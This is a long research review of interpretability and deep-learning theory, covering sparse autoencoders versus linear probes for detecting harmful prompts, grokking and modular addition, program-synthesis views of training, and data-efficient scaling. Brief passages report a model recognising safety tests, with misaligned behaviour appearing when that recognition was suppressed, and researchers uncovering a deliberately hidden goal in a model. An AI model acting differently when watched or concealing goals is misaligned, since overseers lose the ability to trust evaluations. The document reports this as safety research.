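The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Detectors with at least five latents came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on the new ones, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

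Part of the reason was that the autoencoders had discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations did almost as well as before on familiar prompts, but its score on the new ones fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the better autoencoder. A drop of 0.048 is roughly the difference between misordering one pair of prompts in a thousand and misordering one in twenty.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that autoencoders did worse on average than simple methods across a large collection of datasets. This held in every condition they tested, including few examples, unbalanced classes and mislabelled data. Early results had often looked promising, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers searched harder for a good alternative method. In a test by Bricken and colleagues, however, autoencoders had a slight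 advantage in detecting misuse of biology when the detector used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

These results count against autoencoders as detectors, but they support the weak version of the hypothesis. A linear probe is a direction, and one such probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even under jailbreaks absent from its training data. The results are ambiguous for the strong version. Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for the autoencoder's failure: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, the autoencoder may have learned those concepts badly or missed some, or its latents may capture accidental patterns just as well as real ones. They were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the linear probe.

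The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set alone contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before comparing the methods, which helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that people could find such flaws in simpler ways, such as looking at the texts that a linear probe responded to most.

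### Practical tests or full understanding

DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing research on autoencoders and later explained its broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). The team says it had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores without learning what a better score was good for. It now recommends choosing a task whose result would change one's mind about whether the work helps with safety, and trying the simplest methods first.

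Their leading example comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before releasing it and found none. But the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Directions from autoencoders worked no better than one found by a simple method.

Nanda and colleagues still think autoencoders are powerful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. The method helped researchers discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that models plan ahead. In one exercise, it also helped researchers find a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model. Once researchers know what to study, Nanda and colleagues recommend building a dataset for that purpose instead.

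In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the original aim of full understanding. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which often exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Someone who knows why a safety method works also has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from present ones.

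Gao thinks researchers can measure progress, so he doesn't ask for unlimited patience. For example, they can replace a latent's real activity with the activity its description predicts and check whether the model still works. Current methods score zero on the strictest tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve. He also cites progress in finding simpler circuits. In 2022, researchers' explanation of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but it did so in new models that it had trained to have few connections, so this doesn't yet help to explain existing ones.

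A sceptic replied to Gao that full understanding is probably impossible. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure that could change the answer. Weaker arguments might be enough, but self-repair and components that work against the right answer make those difficult too.

Critics of the pragmatic approach object that nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work. Nanda and colleagues accept that basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to pursue it. But they think basic science already attracts too many people because researchers enjoy it, and they suggest reviewing exploratory work after about two weeks.

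Practical tasks are a good way to decide whether to keep developing a tool, but a poor way to decide whether the hypothesis behind it is true. DeepMind's result, for example, has several possible explanations. But supporters of any failing programme can say that its benefits will come late, so that argument is persuasive only alongside intermediate results like Gao's smaller circuits. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Nanda and colleagues count a falsifiable prediction about a model's internals as a suitable task, even without an obvious use, as long as understanding the behaviour involved matters for safety.

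Anthropic had been the main lab pursuing the ambitious programme. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described resolving superposition as the foundation for everything his team hoped to do. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) announced that the team had moved away from trying to break models down completely and towards safety work that should produce benefits within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the need for safety work had become more urgent. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. Investigations of real misconduct by AI systems also often depend on what the model was thinking at the time.

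The tools that have become more widely used depend on much less of the original hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. It still uses a single linear map for each layer, so it relies on directions but not on a complete dictionary of them. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into text, and this method doesn't require each feature to have a direction. Monitors based on such translations already run in production, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

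## Is deep learning a search for programs?

In January 2026 Zach Furman, who studies the mathematics of learning, argued in his essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. This is a bolder claim than the claim that features are directions, which is about how networks store information. He says the idea is common among researchers at leading AI companies and that many people probably had it independently, but that few have made the case for it in public.

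### An ideal learner that nobody can run

Furman compares deep learning to Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting any sequence that Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s. The method considers every possible program and keeps those whose output begins with the data seen so far. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so the probability of seeing data x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ whose output begins with } x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

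Suppose the data are 0101010101. A 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints 01 five times and then only 1s. The shorter program gets 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives the next digit a much higher probability of being 0 than 1.

This method's total loss over a sequence exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on the length of that predictor's program. The guarantee holds no matter where the data came from. But nobody can run the method, because no procedure can tell in general whether a program will ever produce more output. Even simplified versions take exponential time.

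In its strongest form, Furman's hypothesis is that gradient descent reaches similar solutions in a feasible time by a completely different method. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, like the logic gates in a circuit. Without that limit, a single piece could take in the whole input and store the answers. He compares the architecture to a programmable chip, a grid of components that an engineer can configure into many different circuits. Training sets the configuration. The hypothesis is about the resulting circuit, not the trivial fact that every network is a program because a computer runs it.

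### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The best evidence comes from grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

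Nanda and colleagues then worked out what it had learned:

1. It turns each number n into the angle 2πkn/113 and represents the angle's sine and cosine. It does this for five values of k, called frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of their sum.
3. For each candidate answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle between a + b and c.
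4. It adds up these cosines over the five frequencies and gives the highest score to the candidate with the largest total.

The second step relies on a school identity, with w standing for 2πk/113:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A clock with seven hours makes the arithmetic easier to follow. There, 5 + 4 makes 2. At k = 1, the number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°, the position of 2. The candidates then score as follows:

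| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the closest wrong answers. This matters more with 113 numbers, because at any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998.

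Ablations confirmed the account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. In the MLP, the algorithm needs only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing. Any of these tests could have contradicted the account. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) later used the same network as a case study for a more formal set of checks.

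Nanda and colleagues also found that the algorithm had formed well before accuracy jumped. The network's performance on its training pairs began to depend more on the five frequencies after about 1,400 passes. Accuracy jumped after about 9,400 passes, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

This is a difficulty for the hypothesis, because these networks didn't generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. A preference for small weights, which the researchers had added, favoured the algorithm, and Furman acknowledges that it's unclear how far this explanation extends to other settings. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that the generalising circuit needs smaller weights than the memorising circuit to produce equally confident answers. It correctly predicted that a network that had grokked would go back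 to memorising if training continued on a much smaller set of examples.

Solomonoff induction would also favour a table of answers when there were few examples, but it would switch to a program much sooner. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits to store, so even if we generously allow 1,000 bits for a program that does addition, it is shorter than a table of 150 answers. Nanda and colleagues' network had about 3,830 examples, and networks like it usually fail to generalise from a few hundred. So training may favour simple solutions, but it needs far more data to find them than Solomonoff induction would.

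### A different algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks don't always learn this algorithm. They trained one ordinary transformer and one with its attention fixed to weight every position equally. The ordinary one learned the "clock" algorithm just described, and the other learned the "pizza" algorithm, which reads the answer from the direction of the two points' midpoint. The clock algorithm has to multiply sines and cosines, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

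The pizza algorithm can be identified by its errors. It relies on the midpoint of the two inputs, so it should do worst when they are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. The clock algorithm's accuracy shouldn't depend on how far apart the inputs are. When Zhong and colleagues restricted each network to one circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on distance. With three circles, the fixed-attention network's accuracy rose to 91%, because inputs that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another.

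This is consistent with the program-search hypothesis, since both procedures are algorithms and both fit the common scheme McCracken and colleagues described. But it makes "simple" harder to define. The algorithm that training found depended on the strength of attention and the width of the network, so simplicity must be relative to the architecture. Unless someone can measure simplicity separately, "training finds the simplest program" may come to mean only that training finds whatever is easiest for that network to learn.

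Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks also fitted neither description neatly. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves that the researchers did not analyse. The cutoff for counting an arrangement as circular was strict, so some of the rest may have used imperfect circles.

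Two tests from 2026 extend the addition results. Furman was less confident that his hypothesis applied to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model to do modular addition with images in place of numbers. The model also grokked, and in the simplest version of the task it used the same trigonometric identities. This is a modest success for the hypothesis, though the underlying problem was still modular addition.

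*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts the architecture to remove ways of memorising that don't use these periodic features, aiming to skip the long memorising phase. It then tests whether the speed-up extends to multiplication modulo 113, which has the same cyclic structure if zero is excluded. A speed-up would show that designers can help training towards a program they already know, but it would be little evidence about whether ordinary training finds programs on tasks where nobody knows one in advance.

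### Three indirect arguments

Furman's examples also include an image classifier in which later units combine wheel and window detectors into a car detector. He also cites the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning, but later evidence from large models has weakened it. He accepts that examples as clean as modular addition are rare, so he adds three arguments based on how networks behave in general, but the behavior in each has at least one other good explanation.

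The first is about approximation. Suppose we want a method that can approximate any function of d inputs to within an error ε. The number of adjustable weights it needs is at least roughly

$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

where r measures how smooth the functions are. If ε is 0.1 and r is 2, ten inputs require about 100,000 weights and a hundred inputs require 10⁵⁰. Image classifiers have a million inputs and manage with far fewer weights than that, so the functions they learn must be special. Furman suggests that what makes them special is that one can compute them in small steps. In support, he cites theorems about functions that deep networks can represent compactly and shallow ones can't.

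But the formula suggests two other explanations. Photographs may vary in far fewer than a million ways, which would make the effective d small, or the functions may be very smooth, which would make r large. The argument also shows only that a compact network exists, not that training will find it.

The second argument is about generalisation. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that an image network that generalises well from real labels can also memorise random ones. Furman's explanation is that training is biased towards short programs, and no short program produces random labels. However, in 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found much the same behaviour in kernel methods, which make predictions from weighted similarities to the training examples. Furman says in the comments that kernel methods aren't doing program synthesis in any non-trivial sense. Explaining these results seems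 to require some bias towards simple functions, but not a search for programs.

Finally, Furman points out that different networks converge on similar representations, and that early layers of vision models resemble cells in the visual cortex. Shared data could explain much of the agreement between networks, and Furman allows that convergence may partly reflect the tendencies of gradient descent. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field produced edge detectors similar to those in the visual cortex just by looking for sparse descriptions of photographs.

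### Rules of thumb and spaghetti code

Large language models also do arithmetic, and the best-known study of how they do it, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), found no single algorithm. It tested four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, by replacing the activity of individual components with activity from a different sum and measuring the effect on the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the later half of the model were enough for it to answer correctly. The study matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, or heuristics.

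One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. If 226 − 68 also activated neurons for answers between 140 and 160 and for answers ending in 8, only 158 would fit all three rules. It would get the highest score, although no neuron had done the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". This mechanism was already the main one early in training, and they saw no sign that it had replaced an earlier one.

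A bag of heuristics is made of small pieces with few inputs, so it arguably meets Furman's definition of a program. But the column method taught in schools is a much shorter program, and it works for numbers of any length. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that training finds simple programs, but not against the idea that it finds programs composed of small pieces.

The finding is also in some doubt. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the same four models, represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. A rule like "ends in 8" repeats every ten numbers, so a neuron that follows it could be representing part of a circle. The heuristics and the helix may well be the same mechanism described at two levels.

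Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose a rival hypothesis that is harder to reconcile with program search. They suspect that ordinary training produces "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network uses disconnected mechanisms to handle the same concept in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. They compare such representations to spaghetti code full of copy-pasted logic.

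Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour. A single picture can therefore show everything such a network does, and another can show the activity of each neuron. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The two outputs matched, but the bred network was built from tidy, reusable parts, while the trained one was a patchwork. Changing a single weight tended to vary the picture in meaningful ways in networks like the bred one, but much less so in the trained ones.

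So a network can produce perfect output without containing a tidy program. This is weak evidence about language models, though. The skull network was trained on every pixel of its one picture, so it had nothing left to generalise to and no advantage in finding a tidy program. Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain, and they suspect the untidiness comes from training towards a single fixed goal rather than from gradient descent itself.

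### Is the claim trivial, or just unclear?

A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory couldn't tell what the thesis of Furman's essay was. The commenter wrote that programs can be seen as fancy curves, so fitting a curve and finding a program are much the same thing. The commenter also objected to the name, since "program synthesis" has for decades meant practical techniques for generating code from specifications or examples. Furman said he chose the name because gradient descent seems to build programs up rather than enumerate them. The commenter pointed out that enumeration is the first technique taught in an introductory course on program synthesis.

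Furman separated two claims. Claim A is that searching for programs is a kind of function fitting, which he agrees is almost trivially true. Claim B is that deep learning, which looks like generic function fitting, in fact behaves like Solomonoff induction. After rereading the essay with this distinction in mind, the commenter was surprised that anyone disagreed, and could not see what networks would be doing other than looking for fairly simple solutions made of parts. But the commenter expected these solutions to be about as modular as living things, with "a lot of crazy coupling and fragility", and not the simplest available. That is a much weaker claim than B, and it is compatible with everything Nikankin and Kumar found. Furman and the commenter ended in apparent agreement, which suggests that the thesis is still loose enough for people to accept different versions of it.

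Another commenter asked why the hypothesis needs programs. The commenter argued that every network of a given architecture has the same number of weights, so training might just prefer simple functions. Furman replied by distinguishing the weights, the effective program they implement, and the function that program computes. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways and then respond differently to further training, because their gradients differ. This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms are program-like.

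The most informative exchange was about tasks that have short programs but that gradient descent can't learn. One is parity, which means checking whether an odd number of k chosen bits are 1. If the learner isn't told which k of the n bits were chosen, learning takes about nᵏ operations, or about 16 billion for six bits among 50. Furman added pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but look random to anyone without the key. If training could learn them in a reasonable time, it would break cryptography. Solomonoff induction would find both kinds of program from little data, so Furman accepts that gradient descent must differ from it.

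His suggested repair is that training finds simple programs that it can reach in stages. Some theory already supports this. If inputs are −1 or 1, the parity of three of them is the product x₁x₂x₃, which is hard to learn when there are many irrelevant inputs. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is longer but much easier to learn, because learning each term helps the network learn the next. In Lakatos's terms, the repair will be progressive if it correctly predicts which new tasks networks can learn, and in what order.

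Furman also concedes that his hypothesis won't be a coherent scientific claim until someone defines a space of programs for neural networks, which nobody has done. Suppose one network contains a subroutine that another lacks. We can turn the first into the second by smoothly adjusting its weights. Its behaviour also changes smoothly, so there is no natural point at which the subroutine disappears.

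He hopes that singular learning theory will help. This branch of mathematics studies changes to the weights that leave the output the same, such as changes to a neuron that never fires. Its main measure, the local learning coefficient, is lower when more of these changes are possible. It resembles flatness, but in theory it doesn't change under rescaling, so it avoids the objection that ruled out simple measures of sharpness. Even so, a low value would show only that a network is simple in this sense, not that it is built from reusable parts.

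### Are messy networks counterevidence?

Most networks look messy inside, which seems to count against the idea that they learn programs. Furman replies that our tools are applied at the wrong level, as in the study of the microprocessor, and that the network may use an "instruction set" we can't yet read. He thinks the program for modular addition was easy to see because that network happened to be shallow and heavily regularised.

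The reply that researchers' tools are too poor to find the programs has some merit, but it can't be a complete defence. Failing to find a program with poor tools is still evidence against one, though weak, and the reply applies only when researchers find nothing. Nikankin and colleagues found working heuristics. In Kumar and colleagues' networks, every neuron's behaviour is completely visible, so a program could be hidden only in how the neurons combine. If Cammarata is right in his recent argument that most neurons in language models have one main function, the reply is weaker still.

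Furman's explanation of the clean cases suggests a test. One could train a sparse version of a messy network, read off its algorithm, and then intervene on the original network's activations to check whether it uses the same algorithm. If it does, that would support the view that constraints reveal programs. Otherwise, the constraint probably created the program.

Three further observations would favour the hypothesis over its rivals:

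- An error that spreads. Researchers could alter the components a language model uses for plain sums until it answered 13 to 7 + 5, then give it the same sum inside a physics problem, a shopping list and a piece of code. If the model has one addition routine, it should make the same mistake everywhere. With fractured representations, it would still be right in some contexts. Shared heuristics could also spread the error, so this would count mainly against Kumar and colleagues' account.
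- A mechanism that grows slowly. A procedure that works digit by digit needs few extra parts to go from three-digit to six-digit sums, while a collection of rules about ranges needs many more. Counting the neurons a model needs at each length would help to separate the two.
- A correct forecast of what training will learn. Someone would have to rank a set of new tasks from their programs alone, before any training, and choose tasks for which smoothness or the size of the weights implies a different order. If networks then learned the tasks in the predicted order, neither kernel methods nor a general preference for simple functions would explain it nearly as well.

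## Would far larger models trained on less data generalise like people?

Gwern Branwen, whose 2020 essay set out the scaling hypothesis, also describes intelligence as a search over programs, but he thinks today's language models settle too early on memorised facts and shortcuts. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, drafted in April 2024 and published in June 2026, he suggests that people generalise better because their brains are enormous relative to the amount of data they learn from. He proposes training language models with 10 to 100 trillion weights on only about 100 million words of text.

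An ordinary language model is trained on a vast amount of text, mostly once, and its weights move to the nearest values that predict the text well. Gwern thinks the weights that capture the underlying rules are much further away, and that two changes would let training reach them. The first is to make the model much larger, because a model with far more weights than it needs has many connected routes from one good solution to another. The second is to raise and lower the learning rate repeatedly, so that high rates push the weights out of one solution and low rates let them settle into the next.

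He calls this catapulting, after a 2020 finding by Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues that very large early steps can make the loss rise sharply and then leave the network in a flatter region. Memorised details depend on precise weights, so repeated disruption would destroy most of them. The model would look poor for most of its training and then start to generalise on many tasks at once, much as in grokking.

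Part of this argument resembles the flat-minima hypothesis, since Gwern assumes that general solutions occupy wider regions than memorised ones. That hypothesis has some support from research on grokking but failed to predict which large transformers generalise best.

### About a dozen puzzles and one explanation

Gwern presents catapulting as the answer to about a dozen puzzles, including these:

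- Data hunger. Language models train on vastly more text than any person hears or reads.
- Adversarial examples. Changes to a picture that people barely notice can make a classifier misidentify it, and a decade of attempted fixes has failed. Gwern cites a 2021 theorem which suggests that networks need many more weights to draw smooth boundaries between classes, perhaps 100 times as many for ImageNet.
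- Childhood amnesia. Adults forget almost all of their early childhood, while a language model can memorise pages of text after one reading.
- Savants. Kim Peek memorised books as a toddler but could not explain many common proverbs. Gwern sees savants as people whose brains work more like language models.

He adds sleep, long childhoods and the sudden spurts in children's development, among others.

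These explanations are all retrodictions, though it is attractive to explain so much with one idea. Suppose each of five puzzles is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the puzzles are independent, the likelihood ratio is 2⁵, or 32, which would raise a 5% belief to 63%. But several of them are nearly the same fact, that people remember less than language models and generalise better. If all five restate that fact, the ratio is 2 and the belief rises to about 10%.

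Many of the puzzles also need their own extra assumption to fit the hypothesis. Sleep fits if its purpose is to shrink the brain's connections, much as weight decay shrinks a network's weights, but this is only one theory of sleep. Savants fit if damage to higher processes exposes a more basic kind of learning that relies on memory. Childhood amnesia is especially weak evidence because an article about it prompted the idea, according to a summary that Gwern timestamped in April 2024.

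One of the puzzles even weakens another. Gwern notes that networks learn about as efficiently as people in some fair comparisons, for instance when researchers redesign a video game so that players can't use what they know about ladders and keys. This suggests that people's advantage comes largely from prior knowledge. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes that case at length, and adds that developers have chosen to train fairly small models on enormous datasets. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that a gap remains even in a fair comparison, because no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of videos, games and books.

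Gwern rates his own hypothesis "unlikely" but gives it an importance of 10, the top of his scale. These ratings are consistent, since a small chance of a very large gain can justify an experiment. He considers the hypothesis important partly because a model that truly generalised might learn moral principles instead of tricks for sounding acceptable. Critics answered that the main difficulty is predicting which goals training will produce, and that better generalisation doesn't solve it.

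### How much data would infinite size save?

There is already a formula for how a language model's loss depends on its size and its data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. The formula is usually called Chinchilla, after a model trained to test the paper's results. The fitted values were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

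Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed budget, the best split between size and data is the one where a 1% increase in either would lower the loss equally, which means

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size term is then β/α times the data term, so together they come to (1 + β/α)B/D^β. With infinitely many weights the size term disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller dataset D′. Setting B/D′^β equal to the earlier total gives

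$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.82^{\,3.57} \approx 8.5$$

A, B and E cancel, so the saving is the same for every model that starts with the best split.

The original fit had errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published figure and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its new fit has an α of 0.3478 and a β of 0.3658, which lowers the saving to about 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text, with both exponents at 0.353, which also gives a saving of about 7.1.

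The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, rounding the saving to a factor of ten. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as much language as a person, and one trained on 100 trillion uses 500,000 times as much. An infinitely large model would still need about 6,000 to 60,000 times as much. Counting everything people see and touch would narrow the gap to perhaps a factor of a thousand, but Patel points out that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent with far less of that input.

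### Does the formula apply?

Gwern replied that nobody should expect this formula to describe a different kind of training. It was fitted to older transformers with mostly standard settings, in runs designed to save compute rather than data. Hoffmann and colleagues say that their runs used less than one pass through the data, and they leave repeated passes to future work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further a run's compute is from that of the runs used for fitting. An infinitely large model is as far from the fitted runs as possible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) defends the formula, but as a guide to dividing a compute budget.

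The few original runs closest to Gwern's regime only partly support him. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for just five models, those with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight. Their losses were much higher than those of other models trained with similar compute, by up to 70%. So the formula does fail for large models trained on little data, but these models did worse than it predicted. None of them had the heavy regularisation that Gwern recommends.

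A more basic problem is that the calculation holds the loss fixed. People probably predict the next token less well than GPT-2, a small model from 2019, yet they reason far better. If Gwern is right, a catapulted model could have a mediocre loss on ordinary text and still solve hard problems that other models can't. The formula is consistent with that possibility, but it does rule out the simpler idea that adding weights to today's models would make them as efficient as people.

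### Training on limited data

Researchers have since studied how to train models when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the 2023 study of limited data found that up to four passes through a dataset are nearly as good as fresh text, and that further passes soon stop helping. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues looked for ways to get more from 200 million tokens.

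With standard settings, too many passes or too many weights made their models worse. Their 1.4-billion-weight model did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual, after which larger models were always better. With N in billions, the loss followed

$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

The exponent of 1.02 is three times Chinchilla's, so Gwern was right that the old constants don't carry over. But a larger exponent also means the benefit of size runs out sooner. At 1.4 billion weights the first term is only 0.035, so under this formula a model with 100 trillion weights would lower the loss by at most that much. This is an extrapolation from four sizes, and a sudden jump at some much larger size would make it wrong.

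Kim and colleagues got more from ensembles, in which several separately trained models combine their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each did better than the formula predicts for one infinitely large model. The researchers estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. Their best real ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, matched it with 3.75 times less.

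The closest test of Gwern's recipe so far is *q0* (2026), in which Mandal, Berman and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. The learning rate rose and fell every two passes through the data, and weight decay was strongest when the learning rate was lowest. They saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, and trained later copies to also match the previous copy's predictions. The final system combined many copies, with weights chosen on separate text. Mandal and colleagues justify combining them by analogy with Solomonoff induction.

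After 256 total passes, the system needed about 12 times less data than a simple baseline, and after 960 it needed 12.9 times less. An ordinary ensemble given 256 passes needed 10 times less. All three figures exceed the 8.5-fold limit for size alone under the Chinchilla scaling law, so Patel's calculation is not a ceiling on what better training can do, although the baselines differ. But there was no sign of a sudden improvement, as going from 256 passes to 960 only lowered the loss by 0.016 and raised the average score on three easy tests from 65.7% to 66.0%.

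Gwern offers a good test for such results: a new method should change the exponent that describes how fast errors fall as data grows, not just lower errors by a constant factor. Suppose a standard model gets 20% of hard problems wrong and a catapulted one gets 60% wrong. If their error rates fall as x^−0.1 and x^−0.3 respectively, where x is the multiple of the original data, the curves cross when x^0.2 = 3, at 243 times the data. At ten times the data, the catapulted model would make 1.9 times as many errors as the standard one, down from 3 times as many, so researchers could see the trend long before the curves cross.

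By this criterion, Kim and colleagues' results count against the hypothesis. All three of their methods improved with more data at nearly the same rate, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24, so the data saving should stay at about five times regardless of the amount of data. But they measured average loss on ordinary text, whereas Gwern expects the difference to appear on the hardest problems. They also did not use a cyclical learning rate. Mandal and colleagues did, but they used only one dataset size, so they could not measure this exponent.

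BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, has produced similar results. In 2023 the organisers reported that the winning entries, which used a modified version of the older model BERT, did better on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. In 2024 they found that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher. Models can therefore learn more from small datasets than people expected, especially about grammar. But Goedecke points out in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* that after four years nobody seems to have produced a leap in generalisation.

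### Is the catapult necessary?

One critic of Gwern's essay objected that a network doesn't have to overfit before it generalises, because with well-chosen regularisation it can learn a general solution smoothly. Another commenter agreed that grokking is unrepresentative of normal training, and compared it to black holes, which are valuable for testing theories at their limits. But they also pointed out that smooth learning doesn't show that enormous models are unnecessary.

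The results of Kim and colleagues support both points. Once they had tuned weight decay, their models improved steadily with size, and the two largest did best with only eight passes through the data. So size and strong regularisation help, without any long period of apparent failure. But the most distinctive part of the hypothesis, that large, repeated steps carry a model to a distant and far more general solution, lacks support. The cyclical schedule in *q0* succeeded, but a simpler explanation is that it produces varied models for an ensemble with little compute.

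### Closing the escape route

Goedecke isn't sure the hypothesis is right but hopes a large laboratory will test it. He argues that language models make mistakes no equally capable person would make, and that people show better generalisation is possible. (Brains may be able to generalise in ways that transformers can't.) Companies have been doing the opposite of what Gwern suggests, training relatively small models on as much data as they can get. Goedecke reports an estimate from the AI model Fable that the full experiment would cost $3 billion to $10 billion. He also warns that it would look like a failure for weeks or months until it worked.

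This last feature is a danger as well as a cost, because a run that will never work looks the same. Gwern says that early attempts may seem to fail because of bugs, badly chosen settings, too little training or the wrong tests. Goedecke expects him to answer the BabyLM results by saying that the models were far too small. They certainly were small by his standard:

| Model | Weights | Training text | Weights per token |
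|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.05 |
| Largest model of Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million tokens | 7 |
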